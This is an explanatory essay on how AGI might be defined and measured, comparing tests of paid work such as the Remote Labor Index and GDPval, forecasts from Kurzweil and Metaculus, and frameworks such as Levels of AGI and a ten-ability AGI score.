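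The second test, the Remote Labor Index, comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) mostly bought finished projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, so clients had already paid for nearly all of the work. They collected 550 projects and kept 240, including product animations, floor plans, logos, sound effects and data analysis. They left out physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, and the median price was $200.

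Three evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it succeeds. To succeed, the AI's work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and be acceptable to a "reasonable client". Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of careful judging than it seems, because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

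The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2%, so it mostly completed cheap ones. Many of the failures were crude. Some systems delivered corrupt files, and one video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The scores rose quickly in 2026. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reported the July result. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, gave the 10 November ranking.

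| Date | Best system | Projects completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months, which fits these figures. It can double only once more, to 83%. The latest jump also depends on a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 was second in November with 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was third with 20.8%.

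Some of the rise comes from better working conditions for the models. Brand and Burnham found that the original runs had a one-hour time limit and little relevant software. By July, each system had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised its work until the work was good enough or the budget ran out. Better models clearly mattered too, since GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% in July. But comparing it with Fable 5 isn't entirely fair, because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and GPT-5.5 had $50.

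### Why the percentages differ so much

The gap between the two tests appears even when both use the same model. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, although the RLI result used a lower setting for how long the model reasons.

Brand and Burnham gave project length as one of two reasons for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. But their comparison with a third test, APEX-Agents, shows that longer tasks don't always mean lower scores.

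| Test | Kind of work | Average human time | What counts as success | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | An AI judge finds the required facts | 30% |
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Experts prefer the AI's work or call a tie | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video and audio | 29 hours | A reasonable client would accept work as good as the freelancer's | 4% |

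The Center for AI Safety later checked whether models' success rates on the Remote Labor Index depended on how long a task takes a person. Success rates did not fall on longer tasks, and if anything rose slightly. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

The kind of work probably explains much more. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents and spreadsheets, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index favours work that evaluators can see or hear, such as a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations. Doing this well requires operating design software and noticing when something looks wrong. In one July project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and did not match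 the picture.

Results also depend on the standard of success. An expert judging GDPval can prefer the AI's work even if a client would have sent both versions back. On the Remote Labor Index, one bad file can make an otherwise good project fail. As a hypothetical example, suppose a project has ten parts and a system gets each part right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete only 3% of projects without a mistake. If it gets each part right 92% of the time, it will complete 43%. A pass rate can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply, even if skill improves steadily.

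Scores also depend on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. With newer models, it was more lenient than people were, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators had passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so an AI judge may be good enough for comparing systems, but not for measuring how much human work they can do.

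*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses one of the strictest standards. It has over 1,000 tasks from 55 fields of non-physical work, and more than 250 industry experts helped build it. On its hardest tier, AI systems fully passed fewer than 1% of tasks on average. According to *AgentTime* (2026), a checker gives each result a score from 0 to 1, and only a 1 is a full pass, so a system that scored 0.9 on every task would have a pass rate of zero. The figure of under 1% is an average over many systems, and the best one may do considerably better.

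### From tasks to jobs

High scores on any of these tests would not show whether a machine can hold a job. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the system everything it needs at the start, and it produces one result. Employees usually have to find out what the task is, ask questions and revise their work. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval tasks, the model they tested did worse.

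Epoch AI has tried to test models on something closer to a real job by giving them its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and having them gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models averaged 65% on the scoring guide in October 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found that none of the six systems met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including Fable 5.2, which had completed 41% of the freelance projects. Epoch is a single small employer with unusual work, so the result may not carry over to other offices, but it fits the idea that doing projects is easier than doing a job.

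The tests also provide little evidence about learning, because they don't require a system to improve from one project to the next. Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless argue that an AI able to automate all current remote work would probably have general cognitive skills similar to a person's and could therefore take on new jobs as they appeared. They add the condition that it must have reached that level "without overfitting". A perfect score alone could not establish this, because it could also come from training aimed so closely at the test that the skills don't transfer.

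None of these tests covers physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimated that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings. Those tasks take up 34% of working hours. Adding the work that language models can affect, it counted about 80% of all working time as "exposed" to one technology or the other. That is more than half, but OpenAI's Charter requires machines to outperform people. Exposure is a much lower standard, which a robot can meet by doing a task only in a limited setting, such as stacking shelves in a demonstration room.

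Machines are much further from meeting a definition that includes cost. Anthropic found that robots are cost-competitive with people for 0.3% of job tasks, and estimated that reaching 10% will take 40 years if prices keep falling at past rates.

Software costs less per attempt than a freelancer, but failed attempts raise the cost of each acceptable result. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project in July, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, while the freelancers charged $633 on average. With the same budget and November's success rate, the cost would fall to about $360. These are upper estimates of the software's cost, because many attempts cost less than the limit, but they leave out the pay of whoever has to find the failures.

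### How much work employers give to machines

Figures on use are much lower than the best test scores. The share of US businesses telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). A firm that uses a chatbot for emails counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department, so AI's share of the work could be far below 22%.

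Large companies are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would now involve about twice as much coding as before. Releases may have risen less because people still have to decide what to build and check that it works, or because much of the extra code is not worth releasing.

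### The case against treating AGI as a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued a year earlier that a gap like this should be expected. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) set out their case, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), where both have affiliations, summarised it. They contrasted AGI with the first atomic bomb, which obviously worked and changed world politics almost at once. They expected that no level of ability would clearly mark the arrival of AGI, and that its economic effects would take decades.

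Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the history of electricity, computing and the internet. Each needed years of further work before it changed the economy, because companies had to develop products, train staff and reorganise, and governments had to write new rules. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the period was remarkable because that growth lasted for decades. They therefore think that an announcement of AGI, however AGI is defined, should not change what a business or a government does.

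They also object to the Charter's definition. They argue that whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work is a fact about the world and not about the system, so testing it in a laboratory would be "a category error". Their example is a medical researcher. Society will not let an AI run large experiments on people without human control, so no AI can do that researcher's whole job, however capable it is.

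Lastly, they call humans "a moving target". When machines make some tasks cheap, people move to other tasks, and the machines have to catch up again. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, gives this some support. It found that demand for freelance work was shifting, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. But both companies benefit from the message that AI creates work, and growth in one kind of project doesn't show that displaced freelancers are getting that work.

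### Two replies

One reply is that a definition can be about what machines are *able* to do, as in the AI Impacts surveys, and that the medical example confuses ability with permission. A surgeon who moves to a country that does not recognise her licence can still operate, even though no hospital there will let her. Patwardhan and colleagues defend GDPval similarly. They regard adoption figures as informative but late, and want to know what models can do before companies have finished reorganising around them.

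This reply answers the charge of a category error, but it doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor. They also say that nobody can convincingly simulate messy real work, so nobody will know whether a system could do most jobs until people have tried it in them. The difference between Fable 5.2's freelance score and its result at Epoch suggests they have a point. Still, a trial in a few hundred workplaces would be enough to estimate a system's ability, and it would not take decades or require the whole economy to adopt the system.

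The second reply is that AI may speed up its own adoption. Adopting a technology involves developing products, training staff and redesigning how offices work, all of which is economically valuable work. If machines outperformed people at most such work, they could presumably do much of what adoption requires. Earlier technologies, such as electric motors, could not do this, so they may be a poor guide to how quickly AI would spread.

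This reply is weak because some delays aren't caused by a shortage of skilled work. Legislators have to agree on a law, patients have to trust a diagnosis, and a good plan for using a robot that costs more than a human worker won't lower its price. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest parts of the economy to hold back the rest. Current adoption figures can't settle the question, because current systems don't yet meet the Charter's definition and so can't do most of the work of adoption.

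### What would prove each side wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about speed if output per worker jumped across most sectors, including heavily regulated ones such as healthcare, within about five years of systems becoming highly capable. They would be wrong about testing if scores from controlled tests turned out to predict which jobs employers could successfully hand over to systems. The freelance market should provide an early check. If systems can complete 41% of projects like those in the Remote Labor Index for less than a freelancer charges, clients should soon stop paying people for many such projects.

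People who define the milestone by ability also have to say what evidence would count against their claim. Otherwise they could explain away any amount of human employment as slow adoption. The clearest evidence would come from trials in which an employer gives a system a whole job for several months, with the same information and permissions as a person. If systems with near-perfect test scores kept failing such trials, that would show that the tests measured something narrower than the ability to work. If the systems passed and employers still preferred people, the claim about ability would hold, and Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the economy.

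The prediction that AI will speed up its own adoption needs a separate test, which can begin only after machines pass trials of that kind. If capable systems are legal and cheaper than staff, but companies still take as long to benefit from them as American factories took to benefit from electricity, then AI will have done little to speed up its own adoption.

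## Which thresholds of general ability are supposed to come earlier?

Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity would follow in 2045. Chalmers allowed decades between human-level AI and AI+, and decades more before AI++. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median estimate of the time from a "weakly general" AI to superintelligence is a little over two years. These intervals differ partly because people disagree about the speed of progress and partly because they measure between different thresholds.

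### The Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing described in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* A judge can ask about a sonnet, then a sum, then a chess position, so a machine that passes a thorough test probably has broad ability.

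The thoroughness of the Turing test depends on its rules. Turing predicted only that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes, which a program can fill with small talk. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues wrote in *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, that language models already passed "some framings" of the test. They thought that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool, and rejected it as a measure of AGI.

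In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a machine would pass a much harder version of the test by 2029. Three judges each interview one machine and three people, for two hours apiece, and then rank the four from least to most human. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and it must rank level with or above at least two of the three people. A machine could therefore pass a five-minute test years before it passed this one.

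### What Kurzweil's 2045 measures

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that computing power would not create intelligence without the right software, and that studying the brain was the way to get that software. He expected brain scanning to contribute to an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, which left a few years to build a machine that could pass the Turing test by 2029, as he had predicted. Engineers have since produced fluent conversation by training language models on text, without any such model of the brain. His date could therefore turn out to be right even though his reasoning was wrong.

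The 2045 date comes from a separate calculation with three inputs:

- A human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second (a 1 followed by 16 zeros). For ten billion people, a rounded-up world population, that makes 10²⁶.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains combined.
- The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000.

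Kurzweil forecasts that the computing capacity people buy in a single year will then be 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Some summaries of the book say that $1,000 will buy this much, which overstates his forecast by a factor of a billion.

Kurzweil made the same calculation for the early 2030s and concluded that the result would not yet be a singularity, because it would not profoundly expand intelligence.

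| Period | $1,000 buys (calculations per second) | $1 trillion buys | Compared with all human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2030s | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | Equal |
| Mid-2040s | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ | A billion times as much |

If the early 2030s means 2032, the ratio doubles about every five months between the two rows. At that pace it would reach about 200 million in 2044, one billion in 2045 and five billion in 2046. Nothing in particular happens at a billion, so a person living in 2045 would need sales figures for computer chips to tell that the singularity had arrived. Someone who thought a factor of a million was profound enough would date the singularity to about 2041.

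The date also depends heavily on how fast computing gets cheaper. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of one brain, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by around 2020. Getting from there to 10²⁶ by 2045 takes 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. If the price-performance of computers doubled every two years instead, they would take until 2086. The estimate of the brain's computing power matters less. Kurzweil gave a figure as high as 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's mind, which would delay the billionfold mark by only about four years at the pace he expected by then.

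Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines between 2029 and 2045. They would gradually add computing devices to their brains until most of their thinking took place outside the original tissue. He expected the technology for copying a whole mind into a computer to arrive by 2040. He thought the resulting intelligence would still represent human civilisation.

A gap of 16 years makes sense if the total amount of computing in the world is what matters. One human-level machine adds little to a world that already has millions of scientists. But if its owner can cheaply make a million copies, the gap could be much shorter, depending on how much each copy costs to run.

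### Does Chalmers's argument need an extendible method?

Chalmers's argument has no calendar dates, and its weakest point is the step from AI to AI+. He assumed that people will produce the first human-level AI by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He also assumed that people will be able to extend the method soon afterwards, and that extending it will produce AI+. Given these three premises, AI+ follows unless one of his defeaters prevents it.

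Some methods of producing intelligence are not extendible. Chalmers gave the example of biological reproduction, which reliably produces human-level intelligence but would not produce geniuses if people had better sex.

One of his reasons for expecting AI fits badly with this assumption. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulated brain would count as AI. Emulation does not by itself lead past the human level, so this argument supports expecting AI but not AI+. His other reason fits better. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. They could also continue an artificial version of evolution past the human level.

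The extendibility premise could fail in at least three ways.

Suppose first that the earliest AI is an emulation of a scientist. Its owner makes a thousand copies and runs each at a thousand times human speed, which gives a million scientist-years of work every year. Vinge would call each copy only "weakly superhuman", because it thinks faster than a human but no better. To reach AI+, the copies would have to discover a method that, unlike emulation, is extendible. They might well do so, but the argument then needs the extra premise that such a method exists and that ordinary scientific talent is enough to find it.

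A system that learns by imitating people might also stop improving near the level of the best people it imitates. Learning through self-play may avoid this limit. AlphaGo started from records of human Go games, while its successor AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaGo at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults and AlphaZero above every human. But every game of Go has a winner, and that result can be used to work out which moves were good. Nobody has a comparable score for running a school, so a method that worked for Go may not extend to such tasks.

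Finally, each improvement might cost too much. Suppose, for example, that the first AI costs $10 billion to train and each 10% gain in intelligence costs ten times as much as the step before. The first two gains would cost $100 billion and $1 trillion and make the machine 21% more intelligent. A third would cost $10 trillion, so nobody is likely to extend the method very far, even though it is extendible in principle.

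If the premise fails in any of these ways, AI+ could still arrive, but Chalmers's argument would no longer give a reason to expect it within decades. Machines could stay at the human level for a very long time. The work milestone might still arrive on schedule, because cheap copies of a human-level machine could do most paid work.

### Metaculus's two definitions

Metaculus, where members of the public forecast future events, has two questions about AGI, one for "weakly general" AI and one for "general" AI. Each specifies four tests that a system must pass.

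| Kind of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Good enough for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots | Two hours of text, images and audio, with judges trying to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects |
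| Mathematics or programming | Better than 75% of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam | 90% of programming problems at the level of a job interview, correct at the first attempt |
| Practical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions written for people |

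In both cases the same system must pass every test. Metaculus rules out a collection of specialised parts and requires "a single system applicable to many problems". It is less strict about proof of weakly general AI, accepting either a public demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developers. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

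On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027. The middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. For general AI, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,800 people had answered the weakly general question, and about 1,900 had answered the general one.

The lower end of the weakly general range was already a month in the past. This is possible because Metaculus dates the achievement from the first public description of the system, even if the judges confirm it later. In effect, the forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance that a company had already announced a qualifying system.

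Two of the tests may be hard to take validly, even for a system capable of passing them. The last Loebner contest was in 2019, and Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) as "Ambiguous". The maths test allows fewer than ten SAT exams in a system's training data, but companies train language models on large parts of the internet, which presumably contain many more. A model that could easily solve the problems might therefore fail because of this rule.

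The median has also moved back and forth. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 2 May 2027. By June 2026, forecasters had moved it almost 14 months later, to 23 June 2028, but that autumn it moved earlier by more than nine months. The change over a longer period is much clearer. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for the two thresholds has fallen from about 50 years to about five, even for the definition that requires a robot.

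The median estimate is that superintelligence will arrive 28.1 months after weak AGI, with the middle half of the forecast between 8 months and almost 10 years. Counting 28 months from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Adding medians like this is only a rough guide, especially since just 357 people answered the superintelligence question. But superintelligence could come first, because a superintelligent program in a data centre would still need capable robot hands to build the model car in the test for general AI.

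### Levels of AGI

Levels of AGI, a framework by Morris and colleagues, rates a system on two dimensions instead of choosing a single threshold. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it does that well. The framework dates from 2023, so its examples are old.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
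|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
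| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles include only people who have the skill. A system's English essays, for example, are compared with those of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Similarly, a translation program gets no credit for outperforming people who speak only one language.

A general system is rated at a level if it performs at that level on *most* cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues deliberately did not fix a percentage, but they expected it to be very high but below 100%, since no person is good at everything either. The choice of percentage makes a large difference. Suppose a system takes ten tests and scores at the 99th, 97th, 95th, 92nd, 91st, 90th, 60th, 55th, 30th and 10th percentiles.

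| Tests on which it must reach the level | Percentile it reaches on that many tests | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 90th | Expert AGI |
| 8 of 10 | 55th | Competent AGI |
| 9 of 10 | 30th | Emerging AGI |

Real systems are uneven in this way. In 2023, chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at mathematics and at getting facts right, so they counted as Emerging AGI overall. In the tests of paid work, as of 2026, experts often prefer AI-produced office documents to a professional's, but AI fails on more than half of freelance projects. Whether any current system is a Competent AGI therefore depends on which tasks are on the list and how many of them count as "most".

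No agreed list of thresholds exists. Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, and suggested that whoever builds one should keep adding new tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence can do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to treating generality as all or nothing. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also proposes five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

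Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which argues that existing tests don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a list of the mental abilities that an AGI should match. The levels have therefore been more useful for describing general ability than for measuring it.

Morris and colleagues also treat autonomy separately from capability. They describe six ways of using AI, from not using it to letting it act as an independent agent, and point out that people may choose to keep a very capable system as a tool. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, includes "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI.

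"Levels of AGI" places the Charter's threshold closest to Exceptional AGI, at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, which is a strict reading of "outperform humans". If the phrase means outperforming a typical professional, Competent AGI would nearly be enough, since it requires beating only half of skilled adults. Two people could therefore accept both the Charter's definition and these levels, yet disagree by two levels about when the work milestone is reached.

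### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of tasks is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities based on more than a century of test results. The paper's version has ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

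| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing connected text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping a list in mind while changing it | 2 | 4 |
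| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although companies had released many stronger models by then. The definition describes tasks rather than setting fixed questions, so anyone can grade a newer model, but two graders may reach different totals.

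Extending a straight line through these two scores would be a mistake, because three of the ten abilities (long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed) did not improve at all between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 is missing, so the total cannot reach 100 unless they improve. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 and came out 29 months later, which would put a straight line at 100 in early 2029.

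The total can also hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises averaging the scores because strength in one ability makes up for failure in another. If the ten scores were multiplied instead, a single zero would reduce GPT-5's total to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

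Equal weights also mean, strangely, that a system can earn as much for keeping a musical beat as for proficiency in chemistry, one point each. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, and an employer would almost certainly choose different ones.

The fixed list has one clear advantage over the Charter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, points out that nobody can quietly narrow the list after seeing what a system is good at. It also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may wait for someone to ask it each question. A system that answers everything correctly when asked, but never notices that something needs doing, might score 100 and still be a poor employee.

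### How these thresholds relate to work

Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition of AGI concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also distinguish AGI from superintelligence and from Recursive AI, which could carry out all of AI research and development without human help. They think some important kinds of AI can arrive before AGI and others after it.

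The thresholds differ from the work milestone in what they compare a machine with, and most of them leave out physical tasks.

| Threshold | Standard of comparison | Physical tasks | Must one system do everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | A person in a typed conversation | No | Yes |
| Weakly general AI | Fixed scores on four tests | No | Yes |
| General AI | Fixed scores on four tests | One, the model car | Yes |
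| Competent AGI | The middle of the range of skilled adults | No | Yes |
| AGI score of 100 | One well-educated adult | No | Yes |
| Work milestone | The whole workforce | Yes, on most readings | No |

Differing definitions explain some of the gap between published dates. The Metaculus median for general AI is 2030, whereas the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Assembling one model car, as the Metaculus definition requires, is much less demanding than doing every physical task at a competitive price. The two groups also answered nearly two years apart, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

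A system can pass a general test and still be unfit for most jobs. To meet the four conditions for weakly general AI, it must chat convincingly, work out what pronouns refer to, do well on school mathematics and explore an old video game. None of these tests shows whether it could run the payroll for 300 employees for a month, which involves chasing missing timesheets, applying the tax rules and noticing when someone has been paid twice. A system without a body also could not wash dishes or help a roofer, two of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

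An AGI score of 100 would be much stronger evidence, but a machine with that score would still be like a person with a good education and no profession. Such a person can't work as a financial examiner on the first day. Their value to an employer depends largely on how quickly they learn the job, and the same would be true of the machine.

Conversely, an AI could pass the work milestone but fail both Metaculus definitions. Suppose a single AI model controls office software and a large fleet of robots, and can do 80% of the jobs in a country better than the people who hold them. Its makers have trained it never to claim to be human. When the judge in a Turing test asks whether it is a machine, it says yes, so it fails the test and therefore both definitions.

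Even if its makers removed that rule, the system might fail the test because a judge could identify it by its speed and accuracy at arithmetic. Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes to avoid this, but an accountant has no reason to want a machine that does so. If the system also had no sense of rhythm and could not judge a melody, it would score 98 of the 100 points that Hendrycks and colleagues require for AGI, even while doing most of the country's work.

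## Must the machine direct its own learning?

Many researchers expect an AGI to learn a job within a few months, as an employer expects of a graduate with no experience. Some define intelligence as the ability to learn. But "learning by itself" can mean at least four things. Today's AI systems are good at adapting within a single session and much worse at keeping what they learned.

### Four kinds of learning

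Suppose a company uses an AI system to keep its accounts. The system could learn in any of these ways:

- It adapts within a session. One supplier prints the tax in an unusual place on its invoices. The system misreads two of them, an accountant corrects it, and it reads the next thirty properly.
- It keeps what it learned. A month later, in a new session, it reads that supplier's invoices properly from the start. Researchers call this continual learning.
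- It chooses what to learn. It finds that most of its mistakes involve foreign currencies, asks for last year's foreign invoices and practises on them, although nobody told it to.
- It changes the way it learns. It finds that corrections last longer when it works out why it made the mistake, and does so after every mistake from then on.

A system can have one of these abilities and lack the others. It might remember every correction for years but never look for anything to practise on. Self-directed learning means both choosing what to learn and keeping the result. It doesn't require a system to change how it learns, although one that did would probably progress faster.

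Each ability also needs its own test. An examiner can observe adaptation in one session, but has to test the system again on another day to see what it retained. To see whether the system chooses what to learn, the examiner has to give it time without instructions.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) proposed a learning machine in the same paper as his test, mainly to save work. He guessed that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to pass the test. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty programmers working at that rate would need about fifty years. He thought it would be quicker to simulate a child's mind and then educate it.

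The child machine's education depends heavily on a teacher. Rewards make a behaviour more likely and punishments make it less likely, but each gives the machine very little information. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to give instructions in a symbolic language as well. He had taught one simple machine a few things, but did not consider the experiment a success. Because the teacher chooses the lessons, the child machine has to adapt and remember, but does not have to decide what to learn.

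Turing allowed, to some extent, for a machine that changes its own methods. One of his sample rules was not to use a slower method once another had proved quicker, and he thought the machine might produce some rules of this kind itself.

Turing treated learning as a way to build the machine, not as part of his standard for success. The judge sees only the conversation, so a machine that programmers wrote line by line could pass as easily as one that a teacher educated.

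### The prediction in Life magazine

Twenty years later, learning was expected to produce superhuman intelligence. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and quoted Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist within three to eight years. The machine would then "begin to educate itself with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

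The article appeared in Life magazine on 20 November 1970. Minsky later insisted that Darrach had misquoted him, as Pamela McCorduck recounts in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI. The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed. Other researchers Darrach consulted often gave 15 years instead, but he wrote that they all expected such a machine.

The order of events in the prediction is odd, because an average human can already learn from a book, so a machine would presumably have to be teaching itself before it reached that level. Darrach reported that no program could yet browse through a book or watch television and "grow as he goes, as a human being does". If a machine had to gain that ability before it reached the human level, only the speed of its learning could be new at that point.

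In a later interview, Minsky gave learning a different role, as evidence that a theory of the mind is correct. As Horgan reported in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Minsky expected the final theory to be extremely complex and suggested checking it by building a machine. The machine would begin with the mind of an infant and develop by watching films and handling toys.

### Definitions that include learning

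In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He regarded skill as only the output of intelligence. Developers who know the task in advance can produce as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, but the resulting system may be unable to do anything else.

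In simplified form, Chollet's measure divides the difficulty of what a system had to work out by the sum of its starting knowledge and the experience it needed. Suppose two programs with almost no prior knowledge reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. A test of skill would rate them equal. By this measure, the first is about 100,000 times as intelligent, at least for that game. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a related point by comparing AI with a learner driver.

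Chollet thought general intelligence was a matter of degree and compared it to physical fitness. A fit person can swim, climb and play basketball, but could not survive on the surface of Venus, so even human fitness is general only within a certain range. Anyone who wants a threshold for AGI must therefore choose a range of tasks and a level of efficiency. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since defined AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

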